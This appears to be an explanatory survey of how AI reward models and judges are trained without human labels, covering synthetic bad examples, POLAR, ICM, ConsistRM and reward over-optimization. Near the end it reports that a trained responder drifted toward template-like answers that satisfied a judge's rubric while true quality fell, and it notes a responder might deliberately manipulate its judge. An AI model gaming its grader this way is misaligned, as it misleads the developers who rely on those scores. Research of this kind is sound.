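On VL-RewardBench, which played no part in that choice, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It was right on 81.0% of the comparisons that test for invented details, but on only 47.5% of the general ones, slightly worse than guessing. Its lead comes largely from comparisons that involve the kind of mistake the edits imitate. On a newer test, MMRB2, it scored 59.9% and GPT-4o scored 59.7%. The same Qwen model scored 64.6% on MMRB2 with no extra training when prompted to write out a verdict, so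 the head doesn't capture all of the model's ability to judge quality. But the head needs much less computation to run, since it generates no text.

### What the ideal score measures

Li and colleagues also prove what such training optimizes for. For any two texts a and b, P(a) and P(b) are how common each text is among the good examples, and Q(a) and Q(b) are how common each is among the bad ones.

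1. Training draws a good example and a bad example independently. The pair comes up with a as the good one in proportion to P(a) × Q(b), and with b as the good one in proportion to P(b) × Q(a).
2. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted chance that a beats b equals the share of these pairs in which a is the good one.
3. The odds of a beating b are then P(a)Q(b) / P(b)Q(a). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds.
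4. So s(a) − s(b) = log(P(a)/Q(a)) − log(P(b)/Q(b)).
5. This holds for every pair at once if s(a) = log(P(a)/Q(a)) + C, where C is any constant.

The ideal score is therefore a log density ratio, which measures how much more common a text is among the good examples than among the bad ones. The formula doesn't include quality itself, so anything that differs between the two sets will affect the score, whether or not the developer meant it to.

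Suppose 80% of the good captions are accurate and 20% of the bad ones are. Suppose also that 90% of the good captions are long and 10% of the bad ones are, and that length and accuracy are independent within each set. A caption's score is then the sum of two logarithms. Being accurate adds log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and being inaccurate subtracts the same amount, while being long adds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and being short subtracts the same amount. A long, inaccurate caption scores 0.81 and a short, accurate one scores −0.81. The ideal judge therefore prefers the inaccurate caption, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen that preference.

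Real captions and bad examples need the same mix of lengths among captions with the same content, because matching the overall mix isn't always enough. Real captions of beaches might be mostly short and those of streets mostly long, with the bad examples the other way around. Each set could then be half short and half long overall, but a short caption of a beach would still score higher than a long one.

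Real judges only approximate the result in the proof, which assumes a judge that can give any score to any text. The proof covers comparisons between a caption and an edited version of a different caption, which make up seven-eighths of the comparisons in Li and colleagues' batches of eight. The rest compare a caption with its own edit. A linear head also can't match the ratio exactly. With a standard penalty on large weights, its weights point along the average difference between good and bad examples, and the pairs it still gets wrong count most toward that average, so what it learns still depends on the choice of pairs.

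### Authorship and length

Li and colleagues trained a head to score human captions above a model's captions of the same images. The human captions were probably more accurate, but the head scored 0.360 on Multimodal RewardBench, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When it was used to choose among 16 model-written captions, the chosen captions mentioned objects missing from the image more often than randomly chosen ones did, in all four test settings.

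The head had learned to recognize human writing. The test compares two model-written responses, and the one that looked more human apparently tended to be the wrong one. In another version, the good examples were the model's own captions and the bad ones were edited copies of them. That head scored 0.689, the same as one trained on edited human captions, so a model can write the good examples without lowering the score as long as the bad ones have the same author.

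Length caused a subtler problem. About two-thirds of the edited captions have exactly as many words as the originals, and the edited set is only about 5% shorter overall. Even so, the heads learned to use length. The 2-billion-parameter judge's scores fell as responses got longer (correlation −0.57), while the 8-billion-parameter judge's scores rose (correlation 0.44). In the safety and bias part of Multimodal RewardBench, where length happens to predict the correct answer, the smaller judge scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%.

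The two judges learned from the same kinds of edits, so the edits alone can't explain the difference. Comparing two captions of the same length doesn't train a judge to favor long or short ones, but it doesn't train the judge to ignore length either. How length affects the judge's scores then depends on other comparisons and on how the frozen model represents length, so a developer who wants a judge to ignore length has to test whether it does.

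### Similar benchmark scores, different judges

Li and colleagues also trained two heads on separate parts of the edited captions, sorting the pairs with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. One head learned from edits that did not lower CLIP's score, and the other from edits that lowered it the most. On the five parts of Multimodal RewardBench that the team used to compare heads, they scored 59.7% and 60.3% respectively, practically a tie. On VL-RewardBench, the second head did better on hallucination comparisons (78.4% correct versus 72.0%) but worse on reasoning ones (56.8% versus 63.4%).

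The first benchmark alone gives a developer no reason to prefer either head, but one is 6.4 points better at spotting invented details. The cause of this gap is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point. Many of the edits CLIP missed were therefore in text it never read, so the two heads may differ because of where the errors were rather than what they were about.

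Benchmark scores were no better at predicting which judge would be most useful for best-of-N selection. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 500 hard questions about images 16 times each. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 64.8% |
| Most common answer | 66.8% |
| 8-billion-parameter judge | 74.0% |
| Answer an untrained model finds most probable | 76.0% |
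| 2-billion-parameter judge | 77.6% |

The larger judge scored 65.8% on the five benchmark parts and the smaller one 60.2%, but the smaller one did better here. Neither clearly beat the untrained model. Taking the most common answer helped little because the model writing the answers often repeated the same wrong answer. On two standard question sets where its answers agreed mainly when they were right, the most common answer beat the trained judge by 1.4 to 3.8 points. How much a judge helped depended more on the answering model's mistakes than on the judge's benchmark score.

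The trained judges didn't help with captions. In one setting, 37.4% of the model's default captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. When the 8-billion-parameter judge chose from 16 captions, 40.0% of its choices had this error, while always choosing the best of the 16 would have reduced the figure to 9.0%. Yet when Li and colleagues planted a single error in a caption, every judge ranked the original above the altered copy at least 93% of the time. The judges had learned to notice an edit, which is easier than deciding which of 16 differently worded captions is the most accurate.

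### POLAR: recognizing which model wrote a text

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a method that trains a judge to tell whether two texts come from the same policy, meaning a language model that writes responses. POLAR's judge is therefore meant to learn authorship, which misled the judge trained on human and model captions.

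For each prompt p, one model writes two responses, A₁ and A₂, and another writes one, B. The judge sees A₁ as a reference and has to score A₂ above B. The loss is

−log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B))

where r is the score of the last response given the prompt and the reference. The texts came from 184 policies, made up of 106 published models and 78 saved stages of one model's training. The 7-billion-parameter judge learned from 3.6 trillion tokens, which took 912 specialized processors a little over a week. Reward-based scaling used about 300,000 times less text.

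POLAR needs a reference answer to score a response. If a strong model wrote the reference, a high score means the new response resembles that model's work. This avoids defining quality in advance, but someone has to choose a model worth imitating and pay for its answers. Dou and colleagues have tried using references from other prompts that call for similar reasoning, with encouraging early results.

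The released judges also depend on human labels. After the first stage, Dou and colleagues trained them on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response served as the reference, and the judge learned to score the second above the third. They tested the judges in the same way on new questions. When it had learned only to recognize the author, the smaller judge, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 66.3% at predicting preferences. This was hardly better than the 65.5% from measuring each response's similarity to the reference with an off-the-shelf embedding model. Training on the human rankings raised the judge's score to 74.0%.

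The first stage helped more when the judge supplied rewards. Training InternLM3-8B-Instruct with the 7-billion-parameter judge raised its average over 20 benchmarks from 56.5 to 63.2. A judge that had learned only from the human rankings raised it to 60.8, and one that also worked without references raised it to 59.7. The references came from stronger models (GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models), but training InternLM directly on them left its average at 56.4, so using them in the judge evidently worked better than imitating them.

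### When "more like the real text" means "better"

In reward-based scaling, the bad examples are continuations of other passages. The ideal score is therefore log(P(r | p) / P(r)), where P(r | p) is how often continuation r follows beginning p, and P(r) is how common r is in the whole collection. This is the pointwise mutual information of p and r, which measures how strongly the two texts go together.

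A false continuation can score as high as a true one if both are equally associated with the beginning. Suppose that after a beginning about the Great Wall of China, 40% of continuations correctly say that it can't be seen from the Moon and 10% say that it can. In the whole collection, these continuations make up 0.8% and 0.2%. Both are 50 times as common after this beginning as in the whole collection, so they get the same score. The true continuation is four times as common as the false one in both places, so that advantage cancels out.

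For many questions, though, the right answer depends on the prompt. One page in the mathematics collection has a problem about finding the height of a room whose floor is 24 by 48 feet and whose longest diagonal is 56 feet. The answer, 16 feet, goes with those numbers much more than 15 feet does. "Twelve minutes" goes with hard-boiled eggs more than with runny ones. In such cases, a judge that has learned which texts go together has also learned something about which answers are right. This may be why mathematics improved most in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but the training text was about mathematics, which could also explain the result.

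The judge learns such details only if the wrong continuations are close enough to the right ones. When Li and colleagues used only captions of other images as bad examples, the judge got 99% of these comparisons right but did slightly worse than an untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. A judge can learn to reject a caption about horses for a picture of a kitchen without learning to choose between two captions about horses.

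Small edits avoid the Great Wall problem because both texts have the same topic. Suppose 80% of the original passages state the fact correctly, and each edit replaces the fact with the myth or the myth with the fact. The correct version is then the original in 80% of pairs, and the ideal judge scores it log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points higher. The correct version scores higher as long as the originals are right more often than their edited copies, even if some originals are wrong.

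A judge trained on edits might learn to recognize unedited text rather than accurate text. Li and colleagues tested for this with edits that left a caption true, so an accurate judge should have no preference between the two versions. The 2-billion-parameter judge chose the original 51.2% of the time, close to the ideal 50%. The 8-billion-parameter judge chose it only 29.1% of the time, so it must have favored some irrelevant feature of the edited captions. An untrained model that picked the more probable text chose the original 91% of the time, so it is good at detecting real text but poor at judging whether a change matters.

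The most useful bad examples were mistakes made by the models being improved. Li and colleagues collected 3,462 pairs of responses from these models, each with one success and one failure according to an automatic check. For captions, the check was for mentions of objects that weren't in the picture. The captions chosen by a head trained on these pairs mentioned missing objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the models' default captions did, while the earlier heads had brought no improvement. But the new head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, down from 67.9% for the head it replaced. Li and colleagues used the same check to label the pairs and to measure the result, so the captions may not be more accurate in other ways.

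## Consistency as a substitute for labels

A developer may have thousands of prompts and responses but no reference answers, planted flaws or automatic checks to show which responses are good. A language model can still judge the responses. Several methods treat agreement among its judgments as a sign that they are right, and use that agreement to create training labels.

Agreement can mean three different things, which two answers about boiling an egg can illustrate:

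- Repeated judgments can agree. If a judge compares the answers eight times and prefers the six-minute one in seven of them, a majority vote labels that answer as better.
- Judgments can obey a logical rule. If the six-minute answer is better than the twelve-minute one, the reverse can't also be true, so a judge that asserts both has made a mistake somewhere.
- Labels can be predictable from one another. If other labels in the collection mark factual errors as bad, a model that sees those labels can predict a bad mark for the twelve-minute answer.

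A vote applies to a single pair of responses, and a logical rule usually connects responses to the same prompt. A method based on how well labels predict one another can also connect labels for unrelated prompts, so it can use a whole collection of labels at once.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses a pretrained base model to label claims as true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another.

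The search tries to maximize the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims) − I(D)

where D is the set of labeled claims, xᵢ is one claim, yᵢ is its label, and I(D) counts the contradictions between labels. The constant α was between 20 and 50 in the experiments. To find each probability, the system puts the other claims and their labels into the model's prompt as examples, and reads off the probability of the label for the remaining claim.

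Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two claims, each paired with its reverse. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is that hacking unit tests (cheating the checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code. The logical rule is that a claim and its reverse can't have the same label. The probabilities in the table are invented, and are the same for all four labels in a row to keep the sums simple.

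| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logarithms | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The labels in the first row favor honesty and correct code. The second row reverses all of them and is just as logical, and it scores lower only because the model has learned what "harmless" means. The labels in the third row favor honesty and cheating, so no single idea explains them and each is hard to predict from the rest. The last row is the easiest to predict, because after three "true" labels the model assigns a high probability to another, but it breaks the rule twice.

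A collection of 2,000 claims has far too many possible labelings to try them all, so ICM builds up one set of labels gradually:

1. The system picks eight claims and labels them at random.
2. It picks another claim, usually one that a logical rule connects to a claim it has already labeled. It can also return to an earlier claim and correct it.
3. The model gives the claim whichever label it finds more probable after reading the other labeled claims.
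4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the system tries every consistent way of labeling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. If the change raises the score of the whole set, the system accepts it. If the change lowers the score by d, the system accepts it with probability e^(−d/T).
6. After many repetitions, the team fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

The number T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some of these changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

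### How well ICM's labels worked

Wen and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 models on three tasks. In TruthfulQA, the model has to identify true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In GSM8K, it checks solutions to school math problems, and in Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. The table shows test accuracy after training on different labels. It also includes Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an older method that searches a model's internal activations for a pattern that assigns opposite truth values to a claim and its negation.

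| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 68.0 |

ICM did better than human labels on Alpaca, probably because those labels were noisy. One person labeled each training pair, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's labels may have avoided individual raters' mistakes, as a majority vote tends to.

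The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks because the logical rule for this task used the correct labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. If the model labels London wrong because it is a capital, the rule marks the other three wrong as well. Logic alone doesn't justify this, because one answer being wrong doesn't imply that another is.

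The most ambitious test was a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues took 5,000 unlabeled pairs of responses and had the pretrained Sonnet model decide which response in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest. The pairs were too long to fit into one prompt together, so the team changed the method. The model first labeled every pair, and the system split the pairs into groups. For each group, the system trained a copy of the model on all the other groups and used that copy to relabel the group. If two labels contradicted each other, the system kept the one with the higher model confidence.

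The resulting reward model averaged about 79% on RewardBench, lower than one trained on good human labels for the same 5,000 pairs. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the team's reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%. Human labels lost this advantage when there were few of them. ICM with 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat 512 human labels by 6% for Sonnet and 15.2% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

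The team then used each of the two Sonnet reward models to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger model, scored the assistants' responses. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Human raters might have scored the assistants differently.

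The same team reported in an earlier announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku did better without human labels than with them. Human labels therefore seem to have become more useful with the stronger model. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised labels to regain the advantage once models are much better than people at the task being judged.

### Which parts of ICM matter

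Shrivastava and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the ICM paper, tried much simpler ways of labeling the same data. They measured how much each method closed the accuracy gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and one with many correctly labeled examples.

Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Even when their answers are wrong, they show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. A better method was to have the model label some claims, use those labels as examples for labeling more, and enforce the logical rules after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap when the team fine-tuned the model. So ICM's search may not be necessary on these tasks. Predictability may still matter, since a label that the model chooses after reading other labels is likely to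 fit them.

The logical rules matter more for some tasks than others. When Wen and colleagues removed them, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search nearly always ended by giving every claim the same label.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble repeating the original results. When they ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the system had labeled all 256 examples. ICM's developers confirmed that they had used the same settings, and other researchers told Shrivastava's team of similar problems. Stopping early would have given good labels, but a developer without correct labels can't tell when to stop.

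ICM is also slow. Because each step recalculates the probability of every label so far, doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. Labeling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, while the simpler method labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by around 10 points when the model was trained on correct labels. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to near chance. This makes sense if training on a model's own labels mostly brings out abilities it already has, while training on many correct labels adds new ones. The team did not test ICM at the larger size.

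### ConsistRM: votes with a memory

A majority vote over a judge's runs is a much cheaper source of labels, but it strengthens the judge's existing tendencies. Suppose a judge prefers the six-minute answer in 60% of its runs, and the runs are independent. A majority of nine runs then picks that answer 73% of the time. If the judge prefers it in only 40% of runs, the vote picks it 27% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors that the judge makes in fewer than half its runs but increases those it makes in more than half, and training on the votes can entrench these more frequent errors.

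In *ConsistRM* (2026), Liang, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tried to make such votes more stable. Their judge compares two responses, writes a critique of each and names a winner. It does this eight times for every training pair. The system counts each verdict as +1 or −1, depending on which response won, and averages the eight. It then adds the average of the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training. The sign of the sum determines the new label, and if the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward this time.

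Suppose the judge prefers the twelve-minute egg answer in five of its eight runs. If a vote for the six-minute answer counts as +1 and a vote for the twelve-minute answer as −1, the average is −0.25. Earlier in training, the pair got the labels +1, +1 and −1, which average 0.33. The two averages sum to 0.08, so the six-minute answer keeps its label as the better one despite losing the latest vote.

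The judge learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the label, −1 for one that doesn't, and −5 for an answer in the wrong format. An embedding model also compares the eight critiques of each pair, and those most similar to the others receive an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches the label. Agreement between critiques is a fourth signal. It is closely related to the vote, but it concerns the reasons for a verdict as well as the verdict.

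The table shows averages over five benchmarks for judges built on Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Majority vote alone | 71.7 |
| Human labels, same learning algorithm | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM without the critique reward | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |

ConsistRM scored a point higher than the judge trained on human labels. Without its critique reward, however, it scored slightly lower than that judge, so its labels were no better than the human ones. Liang and colleagues don't report a result for human labels combined with the critique reward, which might have scored highest.

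Memory made the largest difference. Removing it while keeping the critique reward lowered the average to 70.4, below both the untrained judge and the vote alone. This is plausibly because the critique reward reinforces the current majority verdict, right or wrong, so it needs fairly accurate labels to be useful. With memory, the labels' agreement with human preferences rose from about 80% at the start of training to 91.5%. Removing the labels that conflicted with human ones and training again barely changed the average, which went from 73.5 to 73.3.

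In one case, a user asked whether "the NHI" takes a top-down or bottom-up approach. The first response explained that national health insurance systems tend to combine both, and the second described only Taiwan's system. The untrained judge chose the second for its detail. After training, the judge chose the first, matching the human label, and noted that the second assumed the user meant Taiwan.

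Liang and colleagues used human labels to select their data, although they describe their method as free of them. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, and the team dropped those that the seed model already judged correctly in all eight runs, which they could identify only by using the human labels. A developer without human labels could drop every pair on which the eight runs agree, but that would also remove the pairs the model always gets wrong.

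### Consistency between steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the solution as a whole. Training one usually requires people to mark the first wrong step in thousands of solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) replaces those marks with a version of mutual predictability.

Their system proposes a position for the first error in each of about 13 solutions. It marks the steps before the error with a plus and the wrong step with a minus, then joins the marked solutions into one long text. The proposed positions score well if a language model assigns the marks high probability, given the earlier steps and the marks on earlier solutions. A judge then learns to propose positions that score well. As with ICM, marking every solution the same way could produce a high score, so the team added a penalty for batches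 in which nearly all the proposed errors were at the first step or nearly all the solutions were marked as having no error.

The judge's F1 score, which combines its accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, ranged from 39.8 to 58.3 across four sets of mathematics problems. The same language model scored between 26.6 and 49.8 when it judged each solution separately without this training. In best-of-8 selection, the judge's choices were correct 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% for a judge trained on human marks for the same solutions. All ten judges in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test doesn't distinguish between judges very well.

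### From consistency to correctness

None of these methods checks a label against the world, so it isn't obvious why consistent labels should be correct. The argument for ICM goes roughly like this:

1. A pretrained model has learned many concepts from text, including correctness and helpfulness.
2. Labels that follow one of these concepts are easy to predict from one another, because a few examples are enough for the model to recognize the concept and apply it to the rest.
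3. The most predictable set of labels is therefore likely to follow some concept that the model knows.
4. If that concept is the one the developer wants, most of the labels will be correct.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers mathematically, as the logarithm of their joint probability. If the model gives the first of two labels a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.9 after seeing the first, the joint probability is 0.45 and the coherence is log₂ 0.45 = −1.15. If the second label has a probability of only 0.1, the coherence is −4.32. The negative of the coherence is the length in bits of the shortest code for the labels, so looking for coherent labels means looking for a simple explanation, where simplicity is measured by the model's probabilities.

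This preference for simplicity provably gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the true answers. The information about what is right therefore comes from pretraining. The theorem assumes that the developer also has some correct labels, and the case with none depends on a conjecture. ICM doesn't quite fit the theory because it predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

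Some experiments support the second step of the argument. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and ICM's labels worked much better as examples. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when a model predicted how people in different countries or political groups answer survey questions. When label accuracy was equal, coherent labels led to predictions about eight points more accurate. On a set of questions about national opinion, coherent labels did as well as correct ones, with 71.7% accuracy compared with 71.2%.

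Coherent labels evidently convey a rule well, but they would convey a wrong rule equally well. For example, a model that always gives twelve minutes as the boiling time for an egg with a runny yolk would produce votes that agree and labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another.

The fourth step can fail even when the model has no false beliefs. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task they expected to be impossible. They built pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. ICM wasn't told about this preference, and it did no better than random guessing at picking the better poem. The model may well have labeled the poems consistently by its own idea of quality, but nothing in the data indicated that mentioning the sun mattered.

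That experiment used an arbitrary preference, which a developer would rarely want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied more realistic failures. They tested several unsupervised methods, using repeated self-labeling in place of ICM because it takes less compute. In one test, the prompt for a mathematics problem included a professor's answer, which matched one of two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most of them, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods seem to pick up whichever difference stands out most to the model, which would explain why the professor's answer did more harm than punctuation or tense.

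The prompt's wording didn't reliably fix this. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, they mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods should have had low confidence in their labels for the opinions, but were often as confident about them as about the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary, adds that repeated self-labeling eventually marked all the liberal answers as correct. Those labels are perfectly consistent, but a judge trained on them would give political opinions unjustified high or low scores.

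The methods also performed poorly when the training data had few or no bad examples. They were trained on sets of computer command sequences in which all or 99% were safe, and then had to tell safe sequences from malicious ones. No method that learned only from this unlabeled data ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. This matters for judges because most of a good responder's answers are acceptable, and the judge has to find the few that aren't.

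Such failures are hard to notice because a developer who uses these methods usually has no correct labels to check against. A reader commenting on Shrivastava and colleagues' post worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix that passes the latest benchmark. A commenter who appeared to be one of the researchers replied that a method would be worth using if it solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people. The commenter added that training on easy examples with known answers doesn't work well if the hard examples are too different.

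A few human labels may help where the model has the least information. In the survey experiments, ICM's labels did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia and made those for Brazil worse, perhaps because the model's training data contained too little about opinion there. Mahbub and colleagues found that human answers to the questions the model was least certain about helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. This method can't correct the model's confident errors, because it would never select those questions for human labeling.

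### Turning labels into quality scores

ICM labels a claim as true or false, and ConsistRM selects a winning response. The method for turning these labels into a quality score depends on what they describe.

If each label concerns a single response, the probability the judge assigns to "true" can serve as the score. Canavan and colleagues instead use the log probability of "true" minus that of "false", which ranks responses the same way. A solution assigned a 90% chance of being correct scores log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and one assigned a 50% chance scores 0.

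If the labels show which response in each pair is better, a developer can use them to train a single-output judge with the Bradley–Terry loss. The scores then have the same limits as those learned from human comparisons.

A process reward model gives a probability for each step of a solution, and the developer has to turn these into one score. If three steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, their product is 0.34, while the last step alone gives 0.90. Gadetsky and colleagues tried both methods in best-of-8 selection and found that using the last step alone worked marginally better. Their judge reads all the earlier steps before scoring the last one, so that score can reflect earlier mistakes.

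A probability measures the judge's confidence, not the quality of the response. A judge may assign a 0.95 probability of being correct to both a curt answer and a thorough one. To separate them, a developer could have ICM label a series of claims, such as "this response deserves at least 4 out of 9", and add up the probabilities as WildReward does. None of these teams tried this, and the scale would still depend on how the model interprets a 4.

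## Scoring a model that is trained on the scores

A judge that only grades responses has no effect on them. Once its scores decide which response a user sees or which responses training reinforces, the chosen responses include some that the judge overrated along with the good ones, and responses that it underrated are lost. Training also makes the responder more likely to write the same kinds of responses again, so a mistake that the judge first made on one response in a thousand can later affect most of them.

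### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a responder's answers have an average quality of 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, which averages zero, has a standard deviation of 0.75 and doesn't depend on the quality. Both follow bell curves. The variance of the scores is 1² + 0.75² = 1.5625, of which quality contributes 1, or 64%. The expected quality of a response with score s is therefore

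4 + 0.64(s − 4)

so 36% of a high-scoring response's lead over the average comes from the judge's error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general form of this result. The table shows what happens on average in best-of-N selection.

| N | Score of selected response | True quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
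| 32 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |

The gap grows with N because the top score gets further from the average, and a constant share of that distance is error. A developer who trusted the scores would overestimate the quality by 1.5 points at N = 1,000. But selecting from more responses does no harm here, since the true quality keeps rising too.

### When more selection lowers quality

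Quality can fall if the judge's worst errors are on bad responses that the responder seldom writes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The responder writes a good one 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a poor one 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the judge scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The poor response scores highest because of some irrelevant feature, perhaps an authoritative tone.

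On a random sample of responses, this judge looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 between its scores and the true quality. Best-of-N selection gives these averages:

| N | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

When N is small, selection mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones. As N grows, the poor response is more likely to be among the candidates, and the judge picks it whenever it appears. The score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this change.

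*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the judge's score further lowers true quality. Over-optimization is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An inaccurate judge doesn't always cause it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the judge's errors favor the responses that selection or training makes more common. The score-centring penalty that Fan and colleagues used with raw text probably helped by shrinking such errors.

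### Measuring over-optimization

It would take a great many human ratings to trace how quality changes during training. Gao and colleagues avoided this by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people, and treating its scores as the true quality. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against the small judges and checked the results with the large one. The gain in true quality, R, followed one curve for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

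R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized responder and the original, so it measures how far the responses have moved. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.6 at N = 32 and 2.4 at N = 1,000. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

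Larger judges and more training data both improved final quality. Larger responders gained less from the judge but did not over-optimize more. Penalizing the responder for moving away from its starting point affected quality the same way as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues, who used models from the GPT-3 era, warned that their curves might not hold for a responder that could deliberately manipulate its judge.

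More recently, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. For each question, the judge checked the response against a list of written criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. Every 20 steps, the team tested Qwen3-8B on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored these answers.

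The two judges' scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. Claude rated the responder lower after 600 steps than at step 240, and its score fell more steeply on science questions, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

Claude can be wrong too, but greater strictness alone would not explain why its scores fell while the other judge's rose. Its errors could also have changed as the responses did, so Yang and colleagues looked at the responses and found that they had become more uniform and template-like. A responder that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" whatever the rest of the answer contains.

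To counter this, the team left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. This raised Claude's average score over the last 200 steps by 1 to 2 points on medicine and 6 to 7 on science. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak. The peaks were about as high when all the criteria were used, so stopping training at the peak would have worked nearly as well, though finding the peak requires a second judge.

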